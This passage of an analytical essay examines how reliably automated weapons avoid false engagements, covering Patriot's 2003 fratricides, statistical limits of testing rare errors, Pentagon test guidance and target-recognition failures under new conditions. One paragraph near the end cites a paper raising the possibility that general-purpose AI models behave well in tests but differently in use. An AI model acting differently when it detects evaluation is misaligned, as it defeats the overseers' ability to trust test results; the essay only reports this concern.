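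Batteries should also be less isolated than in 2003. In a well-established theatre of war, according to the U.S. Army (2020), a regional air defence commander passes permission to fire to an Army fire control officer beside him, who directs the battalion or battery. But that officer has no direct Link 16 connection and relies mainly on voice or a link borrowed from the host headquarters. The board expected Patriot to turn gradually into a new system called MEADS by about 2015, with radars that covered every direction and much better connections to other forces. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in the design work in 2013, according to DOT&E, its test office.

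### What the later tests found

In 2006 and early 2007, the Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), the first major software release meant to correct the problems of 2003. *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the test office's assessment for 2007, found that Patriot worked with other air defence systems much better than in 2002. The Army also tried a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should make firing decisions.

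Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, was much less encouraged. He reported that fratricides in the simulated battles, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks, matched them wrongly or lost its connection to the network. These were the failures that the new version was supposed to reduce. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Hawley also thought the crews' poor preparation made the results hard to interpret, because a bad outcome might be due to the software, the soldiers or both.

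Training was hard to change. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. Hawley and his colleagues demonstrated a more demanding course, built around difficult cases and expert instructors, and it had good results. Units bought some of the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the training method.

Official tests showed that this achieved little. In 2010 DOT&E concluded that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2013 it again found training inadequate for complex engagements, and the result was worse because many experienced operators had left the unit before the test. In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, DOT&E repeated the finding and noted that it had been true of every major release since PDB-6. Soldiers were still moving between posts too quickly to become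 expert, and each release made the system harder to learn.

The evidence on the software is more mixed. PDB-8, the version the Army tested in 2016 and 2017, aimed to improve combat identification, add better support for Mode 5 IFF and reduce false tracks, all relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. In flight tests, Patriot systems running PDB-8 intercepted all five targets. DOT&E judged it at least as effective as the previous version but found new problems in how people and the system worked together.

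Five successful interceptions show that Patriot can hit what it aims at, but the problem in 2003 was misidentification. A test of misidentification has to include friendly aircraft, some with broken transponders, and count how often the system classifies them as hostile or as missiles. For years the Army's test equipment could not run such a test properly. In its 2006 assessment, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the test office asked the Army to upgrade its simulators to model IFF, and the request was still open in 2010. The office also wanted Patriot to take part in large exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors from several armed services, and was still asking for this in 2017.

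The test office was also still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the Tornado had supposedly resembled. The Army had planned one before 2006 and obtained a suitable target through the Navy, but then lost the target to a higher-priority project. Without this test, the office could not check whether the computer models of these engagements were right.

The test office put the details of PDB-8's performance in a classified report. The public versions do not give the number of friendly aircraft Patriot misclassified in any of these tests, before or after the changes, so they cannot show whether the error rate fell. The restrictions on firing are easier to assess, because requiring a person's consent stops some bad launches even if the software is no better than it was in 2003. But that person may have only seconds to decide and only the same false symbol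 to rely on.

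## How rare must errors be, and can tests show it?

Even if the Pentagon published how many friendly aircraft Patriot misclassified in its later tests, readers would still have to decide how many were too many. That depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the system observes. Even one mistake per 1,000 friendly aircraft would be disastrous for a weapon that watches tens of thousands of them to find a handful of missiles.

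### Bayes' rule and the 2003 war

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let P(H) be the probability that an object is hostile before the system has examined it, and P(N) the probability that it is not. Let P(fire | H) be the probability that the system fires at an object if it is hostile, and P(fire | N) the same for any other object. The probability that an object is hostile and draws fire is then P(H) × P(fire | H), and the probability that it is not hostile and draws fire is P(N) × P(fire | N). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a shot is aimed at a real target:

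P(H | fire) / P(N | fire) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(fire | H) / P(fire | N)]

The prior odds (the first bracket) depend on what is in the sky, while the likelihood ratio (the second) depends mainly on the weapon and its crew. If the number of friendly aircraft doubles and nothing else changes, the odds that a shot is correct halve.

In 2003, Patriot faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft). The prior odds of a missile were therefore 9 to 41,000, or 1 to about 4,600, which the Defense Science Board rounded to a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". Patriot fired at all nine missiles and at two of the 41,000 flights, so its likelihood ratio was 1 ÷ (2 / 41,000), or 20,500. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 4.5 to 1, the same as the ratio of nine correct engagements to two false ones.

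A likelihood ratio of 20,500 is very high, given that doctors usually regard a ratio of 10 as strong evidence for a diagnosis. Patriot left more than 99.99 per cent of friendly flights alone, yet two of its 11 engagements killed allied airmen. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one can make the system look either excellent or dangerous.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, assuming the system still engages all nine missiles. The last column is explained below.

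| False engagements per million friendly sorties | Expected number in 41,000 sorties | Share of engagements that are correct | Error-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 3,000 |
| 49 (the 2003 rate) | 2 | 82% | 61,500 |
| 24 | 1 | 90% | 123,000 |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | 99% | 1.35 million |

At one false engagement per 1,000 sorties, Patriot would have shot down about 41 friendly aircraft, and only 18 per cent of its engagements would have been correct. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a rate of only one false engagement in about 450,000 sorties. A commander who expected chemical warheads might reasonably accept 90 per cent, which would mean losing one friendly aircraft in a war like that one.

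These percentages depend on the war as well as the weapon. Suppose a system with the lowest error rate in the table moves to a region where it encounters one hostile missile and 400,000 civilian and friendly flights. At the same error rate, it would make about 0.9 false engagements on average, so only about 53 per cent of its shots would be correct.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in a test. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

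(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3 per cent.

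To show that Patriot makes no more than 2.2 false engagements per million flights, testers would need about 1.35 million flights without one, which is 33 times the number flown in the 2003 war. A system with a true rate of 2.2 per million would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, and one with a tenth of that rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one error occurred, testers would need about 2.1 million flights in total, with no further errors, to support the same claim.

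Systems that make errors more often are much easier to catch. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, a test of 3,000 flights has a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one mistake. Small trials are therefore well worth running, as long as nobody treats an error-free result as proof that a weapon is safe.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

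Showing that the cars were better than people would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to show a death rate 20 per cent lower. This matters for Schmitt's argument that commanders might one day be obliged to use an autonomous weapon because it is more discriminating. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that it would take about 2.5 million sorties to show that a new system makes 20 per cent fewer false engagements than Patriot did in 2003. Even that figure assumes that Patriot's true error rate is known, but the estimate is based on two events. A very large improvement would be easier to show, so Schmitt's argument is more practical if machines turn out to be many times better than the alternatives.

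### What the calculation leaves out

Treating each sortie as one chance for a mistake is crude. Many of the 41,000 friendly flights never came within range of a Patriot battery. If only a quarter did, Patriot fired on about one in 5,100 of those flights. But a single flight could pass several batteries, and each could observe it many times. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 American and allied batteries and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". That implies at most about one fatal error per million possible observations.

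The test is equally hard whether the testers count flights, observations or hours. Counting observations makes the error rate look much lower, but the testers must then collect many more of them. A standard of 99 per cent allows one false engagement in every 11 wars like that of 2003. The rule of three means the testers need three times that much experience without an error, or the equivalent of 33 such wars, to show that a system meets the standard.

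A rate per flight may be the wrong measure for one of the two errors. If Hawley is right that radio interference created a false missile track, the same track could have appeared with no aircraft in the sky. How often such tracks appear would then depend on how long the radars were on and what was transmitting nearby.

The assumption that trials are independent is a bigger problem. A thousand jets that approach the same airfield in the same way may be worth little more than one trial, because software that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest correctly, and a fault that affects one may affect them all. Testers who count them as a thousand separate successes will greatly overestimate what they have proved.

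### Why simulation cannot fill the gap alone

Small field trials are realistic but provide too few cases. After 300 test flights without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1 per cent, which would allow 410 false engagements in a war of 41,000 sorties. The true rate would probably be much lower, but the test could not show that. The five successful interceptions in Patriot's PDB-8 tests are weak evidence even of how reliably the system hits its targets, because a system that hit only 55 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of hitting all five.

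A computer can quickly simulate a million flights, including friendly aircraft that have broken transponders or fly straight at the radar, without endangering pilots. But the results show only how often the weapon fails in the simulated world. Suppose one real flight in 10,000 involves something the programmers left out, such as an unfamiliar kind of interference, and the weapon fires on 5 per cent of those flights. That adds five false engagements per million flights, more than double the limit in the example, and simulating a billion more flights would not reveal them.

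The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive simulation as a complement to live tests. It mentions the "reality gap" between simulated and real conditions and the danger of relying too much on simulated results. Testers can narrow the gap by comparing simulated results with live data where they have it, but they have the least for the rare events that simulation is meant to cover.

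CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures of a module or system may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations. A classifier that labels 99.9 per cent of recorded tracks correctly could still fail in service if its errors occur mostly when crews are busiest.

### An enemy or a new theatre

All of these methods assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the test, but an enemy has every reason to make them different. A fault that affects one radar pattern in a million is almost harmless if the patterns arrive at random, but an enemy who discovers it can produce that pattern every day. An enemy might also make a missile look friendly to its opponents, or jam their transponders hoping they will shoot down their own aircraft. The error rate then depends on the enemy's inventiveness, which the rule of three cannot measure.

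A new theatre causes a similar problem without anyone intending it. The aircraft, civilian traffic, terrain and radio environment all change, so experience from the previous theatre may be of little use in predicting how a system will perform in the next. Conditions also change during a war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of new military uniforms, which software trained to recognise the old ones could fail to identify. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, then at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argued that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data used to build and check a system.

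A test that follows its script closely may miss the conditions most likely to cause a mistake. According to Hawley, Patriot's mistakes in later operational tests were particularly likely when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

Colijn and Podar go further and argue that AI systems might behave well in tests but differently in use. This is unlikely in a program that sorts radar tracks, because it cannot tell a test from a war, but it is a more serious possibility for general-purpose AI models, which can pick up clues about their situation. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical, so they cannot show how common any of these failures would be in a weapon.

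### What the official guidance requires

The Pentagon describes the methods and tools needed to test AI-enabled systems as "still emerging" on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Its guidebook on autonomous systems, published in September 2025, estimates that the conditions a system may meet could combine in billions to trillions of ways. Twenty factors, such as weather, terrain and enemy action, with three settings each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. With an ordinary machine, engineers can often test a few combinations and calculate what happens between them. According to the guidebook, machine-learning components may lack the physical model that makes such calculations reliable.

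Testers can still cover every pair of settings, such as a dead transponder and a steep descent towards the radar, in a few dozen well-chosen tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions, lists this method as combinatorial testing. This method is good for finding faults, but it does not measure how often they would occur in a war.

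The manual also requires independent test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training. Otherwise, developers could tune the software to pass a familiar test without making it more reliable elsewhere. The version issued in December 2024 excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them matured. It therefore did not cover the kind of model that Amodei later called too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

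The testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which the guidebook reprints, set no numerical limit on errors, so any such limit would have to come from the requirements for a particular weapon. The rules require AI to be "robust according to design requirements" and monitoring to show when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for more tests. Those tests are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements. Leaving the limit to each weapon's requirements is sensible up to a point, since a single limit for every weapon would ignore the base rate. But unless somebody sets a figure before the test, officials who want the weapon can decide afterwards that whatever confidence they have is sufficient.

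Another rule requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. Armed forces need this to respond to new threats, but it complicates statistical testing, because a million error-free trials of the old software do not prove that the new version is as reliable. Developers can quickly run the new version on recordings of the old trials, which is useful, but if they have also used those recordings to improve the software, the results will look better than they should.

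### Reducing what a test has to prove

Besides testing, armed forces can reduce the number of chances for a mistake. If narrower classification criteria had cut Patriot's false engagements by nine tenths but let one missile in 20 through, about 98 per cent of its engagements would have been correct. It would also have missed, on average, nearly one missile in every two such wars. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missile carries and what it is likely to hit.

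Safe corridors instead raise the odds that an aircraft batteries may fire on is hostile. If nine in ten friendly flights had stayed in corridors where batteries held their fire, only 4,100 would have been at risk. Even at the 2003 error rate, about 98 per cent of engagements would have been correct, and showing that a system met a 99 per cent standard would have required only 135,000 error-free trials. The ICRC's limits on area and duration work similarly. Corridors help less if the aircraft that stray from them are damaged and have broken transponders, because those are the hardest to identify.

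Testing by condition can save even more trials. Suppose that dangerous mistakes happen only when a friendly transponder fails, and that this affects one flight in 100. The weapon could then make 220 false engagements per million flights with failed transponders and still meet the overall limit of 2.2 per million. About 13,500 error-free trials with failed transponders would be enough to show that it met this limit. But the engineers would need good reason to believe that the other 99 per cent of flights were safe. They had one in the Tornado case, because the British inquiry found that a valid encrypted reply would have prevented the launch. They would also have to know every dangerous condition, and a test built around failed transponders could easily miss a false track caused by interference.

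Combining results from different conditions creates a further problem. If a system makes no mistakes in 100,000 trials under each of ten conditions, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 30 per million for each condition, but 3 per million for all the trials together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for becoming too pessimistic when analysts combine several bounds. Pooling the trials avoids this, but it is fair only if the conditions occur in war in roughly the same proportions as in the test.

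Engineers can also use what they already know. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, examine how to include earlier evidence when a test has produced no failures. In a simple case, earlier evidence worth a million clean trials would leave only about 350,000 to run. The conclusion would then rest mostly on the earlier evidence, so someone would have to show that it really was worth a million trials. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a broader framework for the Pentagon that combines claims-based assurance, in which developers give evidence for specific claims about a system, with continuous oversight. The framework makes weak assumptions easier to find but cannot supply missing data.

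Staged fielding is the most promising reply. A battery can run its software on live traffic and record every aircraft it would have fired at, while its launchers are locked on safe and people make the decisions. False positives are unusually easy to study this way because no enemy has to take part. Twenty batteries that each observed 1,000 flights a day would record 1.35 million flights in about ten weeks. Most would be easy cases, with working transponders and ordinary routes, so tests with jamming and damaged aircraft would still be needed. But staged fielding would reveal common mistakes before they killed anyone, and the record would keep growing after the weapon entered service.

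The method suits a weapon that stays in one place and monitors heavy traffic. A drone that hunts for vehicles in an unfamiliar country has no comparable record, and its makers may not know the base rate. Recordings from other countries would help only to the extent that the roads, vehicles and people were similar. The guidebook suggests plotting a system's failures over time to predict how it will improve, but says that most such models do not account for changes in the environment.

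Staged fielding also takes time, which armed forces may not think they have. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group that wants Congress to require a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, quotes the Secretary of War's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed". A weapon can enter service early and still produce useful evidence if an operator must approve each shot and someone records what the software would have done on its own, including which targets it would have attacked after the operator rejected them.

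## How well does automatic target recognition work outside its test conditions?

The makers of a drone that hunts for vehicles in an unfamiliar country usually have to rely on tests done elsewhere. Those tests show fairly consistently that automatic target recognition (ATR) does very well on images that resemble its training images, but can fail badly when the viewing angle or surroundings change. Most published accuracy figures are also a poor guide to the danger to civilians, because they measure how well the software tells one vehicle from another, not how often it mistakes a harmless object for a target.

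### From an image to a confidence score

Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. This produces a detailed picture of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal edges and corners reflect the pulses, with a dark shadow behind it. The pattern depends heavily on the radar's position, which researchers describe with two angles. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down, and the azimuth is which side of the vehicle faces the radar.

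Whether the picture comes from a radar or a camera, the network ends by calculating a raw score for every class on its list. A formula called softmax usually turns the scores into confidences. If the raw score for class *i* is *s*ᵢ, its confidence is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Scores of 2 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus" give confidences of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same confidences, because only the differences between scores matter. A combine harvester that matches all three classes badly can therefore be classified as a tank with 67 per cent confidence.

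Engineers can add a way to reject unknown objects, which researchers call open-set recognition. The simplest method rejects any object whose highest confidence score falls below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that this method assumes unknown objects will get low scores, and the harvester example shows how that assumption can be false. Other methods measure how far an image is from the training images, or add yes-or-no classifiers that can all return "no". Safaei and VS (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, proposed an add-on that uses yes-or-no classifiers, because existing target recognisers covered only fixed lists of classes.

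### The grass around the tanks

For more than 25 years, the main benchmark for radar recognition has been MSTAR, a set of images that American military researchers collected in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry carrier and a bulldozer. Researchers usually train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

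The test is much easier than it sounds because the radar has moved by only two degrees and the vehicle is often the same one. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still uses this arrangement. It lists a single serial number for each type, so the same individual T-72 appears in training and in the test. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) measured accuracy on a different vehicle of the same type. Accuracy fell from 90.5 to 84.1 per cent with an ordinary network, and from 96.2 to 89.8 per cent with the best method.

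The background is a bigger problem. German researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the check by training and testing a modern network on images with a large square blanked out in the middle, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of grass. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

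This shows that the grass reveals the vehicle's class, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the background with noise, alone and in every combination, to calculate how much each contributed to the score for the correct class. Across eight networks that scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the test, the background contributed between 27 and 50 per cent. The network with the highest test score relied on the background more than any other network did, and almost twice as much as it relied on the vehicle.

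Radar images of vehicles do contain useful detail. When Shaya showed the network only the central part of each image, with the vehicle in it, accuracy was 98.5 per cent. But nothing in ordinary training makes a network use the tank rather than the grass around it. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of work on MSTAR, adds that researchers know all the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them. It recommends a benchmark with hidden answers.

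### A different place, angle or radar

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder benchmark built by a Chinese team. The team flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory site, woodland, sandy ground and bare soil. They recorded four depression angles, two radar frequency bands and several polarisations (the orientation of the radio waves). They tested ten recognition methods, changing one condition at a time. The table gives the best result in each test. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

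| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: images divided at random | 96.4% |
| Another frequency band | 89.2% |
| Another polarisation | 84.6% |
| Depression angle from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| Depression angle from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| From one sixth of all azimuths to the rest | 29.0% |

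Changes of place and viewpoint lowered scores a great deal, whereas changes to the radar's signal had fairly little effect. The table also makes the software look better than any single method would, because different methods won different rows. The network that scored 96.4 per cent in familiar conditions scored only 19.5 per cent in new places. It coped comparatively well with the other changes, but a buyer who chose it for its score in familiar conditions would have missed the method that did best in new places.

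The starting accuracy of 96.4 per cent is probably also too high, because neighbouring images of one vehicle are nearly identical and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. This may explain part of the drop, but the accuracies after the change are still very low.

Shaya used the same images to find out why accuracy falls so much in new places. His network scored 96.8 per cent on held-back images from the places it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new ones. When he removed the background outside an 80-pixel-wide square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors. Its true effect may be larger, since a typical vehicle was only about 45 pixels wide and the square still showed plenty of ground. But removing all of the background would probably not restore most of the lost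 accuracy, because buildings and trees also change how the vehicle itself looks by hiding parts of it, obscuring its shadow and adding reflections.

He then studied depression angle, keeping the number of training images fixed so that extra data could not explain the results. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Dividing the same number of images among more angles did not help. To recognise vehicles reliably from every direction, armed forces would apparently need many images of each one from closely spaced angles, which are hard to collect for an enemy's vehicles.

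Foundation models learn from very large collections of unlabelled images before anyone trains them for a particular task. The evidence so far is discouraging for researchers who hope this will help the models cope better with new conditions. A radar foundation model that Shaya tested relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs did, and it scored 16.8 per cent in new places. A successor came out in July 2026, but *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) acknowledges that the developers have not yet established how robust it is to a different sensor, resolution or viewing geometry.

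### Vehicles missing from the library

In practice, an armed force will have good images of some vehicles and poor ones of others. Shaya imitated this by training the network on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and of the other ten from only one. He then tested it on the ten from the angle missing from their training images. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the ten types 9.0 per cent of the time and labelled nearly nine in ten of their images as one of the other 30 types. It had apparently learned to assign any image from the test angle to a type that had training images from that angle. Its accuracy had been higher, at 22.4 per cent, when no vehicle had training images from the test angle.

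This matters because the gaps will be systematic. An army can take radar images of its own equipment and captured vehicles from all sides, but it may have few of local tractors, buses or home-made trucks. The system may then identify such a vehicle as something in its library, possibly a military vehicle. The network also recognised 69 per cent of images of well-covered vehicles at that angle, so its overall score would partly hide the problem.

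Shaya suggests checking whether a system's library covers each candidate vehicle from about the angle at which the system took the image, which it normally knows, and passing the image to an analyst if not. A weapon without an analyst would have to hold fire. The rule is easy to apply and does not depend on the network's confidence, but it covers only differences that someone has thought to record, and the library has no entry for a vehicle nobody expected.

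Rejection methods are supposed to deal with unexpected objects, but they still work poorly. *TriScore* (2026) compares recent methods on four collections of everyday photographs and handwritten digits. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of known objects, the better methods also accepted about half of the unknown ones on average. They did well on the digits and much worse on the photographs. *Open Horizons* (2025) found that results depend heavily on the underlying network. At a comparably strict setting, the best error rate was about 38 per cent with a modern network trained on captioned pictures and about 85 per cent with an older one.

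If military images gave similar results, rejection would remove only about half the danger from unknown objects, which is far too little when harmless objects greatly outnumber targets. The better results for radar come from MSTAR. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reports precise rejection of unknown vehicles there, but the vehicles in MSTAR can be identified from the grass around them, so the software may partly have been rejecting unfamiliar grass.

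### Results from the field

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from December 2021, describes a US Air Force test of experimental target recognition software. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the software had first worked with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, he said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90 per cent in the title was the software's confidence in its own results, though people often quote it as the accuracy that officials believed the software had.

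The correction makes the result more worrying, because Arkin's robots could hold fire in doubtful cases only if the software's confidence dropped when it was likely to be wrong. In this test, a rule to fire only above, say, 80 per cent confidence would probably have stopped few of the mistakes. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and Simpson's account does not show which change caused the mistakes.

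He blamed the training data, and armed forces have unusual difficulty collecting it. A carmaker that needs more pictures of pedestrians can send out a car with a camera, but nobody can do the same for Chinese missile launchers. Fine distinctions need the most examples. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) compares a recogniser to a one-year-old who calls every truck a car and learns the models later. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, each halving of the training set lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many images as the last.

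The most important field evidence concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name now covers both a programme that includes target recognition and the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines many kinds of data. AFCEA reported that an Army general gave the platform a "C" in August 2024, but he was not grading how well it recognises targets such as tanks.

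Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026. Maven was wrong about two and a half times as often as the analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The human figure may be unreliable. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to judge their algorithms partly because they had no baseline for human performance. Someone may have measured one later. The comparison also leaves out speed. Software can search areas far too large for analysts to cover and pass them the likely finds.

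Manson's account shows the same pattern as the benchmarks. The developers trained the first algorithms mainly on images of deserts. In the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had contractors retrain the software. The scores began to recover, though Manson does not say how far.

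The recovery is evidence in favour of ATR because it shows that a drop in accuracy need not be permanent. But it required many new images of the enemy's vehicles, people to label them, and time, which are hardest to get in the first days of a war. The early weeks in Ukraine were also an unusually good opportunity to collect images, because a long column of vehicles was standing on a road in the open.

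These figures are all at least two years old and do not show how accurate Maven is today. The newer evidence is mixed. Since 2023, the Americans have gathered a large collection of images of Chinese ships, and Manson reports that an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the most senior American officer. She also reports that "accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be", and that sea spray on a drone boat's only camera can disrupt tracking. In the podcast transcript *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that target recognition on board experimental American drones "has not been successful". She attributes this partly to late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so it is not simply a failure of recognition.

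The best recent measurements from Ukraine come from a Dutch defence research institute. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) took 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war and used a general-purpose model, with no extra training for the task, to sort them into groups such as armoured carriers, military trucks and self-propelled guns. The model was right 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The researchers link the differences to video quality.

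Two scores above 80 per cent are impressive for low-resolution pictures from a real war. But the researchers had already cut out each vehicle, so the model did not have to find it or decide whether it was a vehicle. Since the videos were public, the model's training data may also have included them. The result on the second video shows that a commander could learn little from an average over all three about how accurate the model would be on the next one.

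### Camouflage, decoys and deceptive patterns

An enemy can deliberately make recognition fail. Camouflage mainly causes missed attacks. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles move in the open. He published no data, but a company that sells such drones has little reason to exaggerate their weakness.

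Failing to attack a military vehicle does not directly endanger civilians, but it can do so indirectly if commanders lower the threshold for firing to catch more hidden vehicles. Vehicles disguised as civilian ones would give commanders the strongest reason to lower it.

Decoys cause another kind of false positive, in which the target does not exist. In a US Army exercise in 2020, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile system struck it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was the intended target, so nobody counted this as a mistake, but the algorithm would presumably have picked out an enemy's inflatable decoy too. Striking a decoy wastes a missile, and may kill people if the decoy is beside a house.

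Adversarial patterns exploit the way a network adds up evidence. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and changing a pixel's brightness by one unit moves the "tank" score by 0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.01 has almost no effect. Changing all 10,000 by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5. In the earlier example with a tank, a lorry and a bus, this would cut the confidence in "tank" from 67 per cent to about 1 per cent, although a person might see no difference. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

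Fooling a recognition system this way is harder on a battlefield than on a computer. The attacker has to alter the object itself, not just an image of it, and the pattern must keep working as distance, angle and light change. Paint that deceives a camera may not affect a radar. Keeping the software secret is only a partial defence, because some attacks require no access to the network's inner workings. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on more robust radar recognition, cites a study of such attacks.

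An enemy may be able to fool a network without deceptive patterns, just by changing the surroundings. In one study that Shaya reviews, swapping the background in MSTAR's test images cut accuracy to between 50 and 60 per cent. Developers can train the network on deceptive patterns, or on vehicles pasted into many backgrounds, but each defence tends to remove one false clue and leave others. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast between vehicles and their backgrounds, the networks relied less on the background, but large networks still used its texture.

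### Vision-language models

Amodei gave no test results when he called the most capable general-purpose models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Public tests from 2026 provide a little evidence about vision-language models, which process images and text together and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. These tests measure how well the models interpret images, but not how well they control weapons.

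The largest test, *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), asked 52 models, 43 of them vision-language models, questions about 10,738 satellite images of military scenes in 24 countries. None of the models had special training for the test. *RRS-10K* describes the results as "only moderate". The models were weak at complex reasoning and at locating and outlining the object they were asked about, and they confused places with similar functions, such as airports, training grounds and launch sites. The paper went to a journal in May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year, and general-purpose models have been improving quickly.

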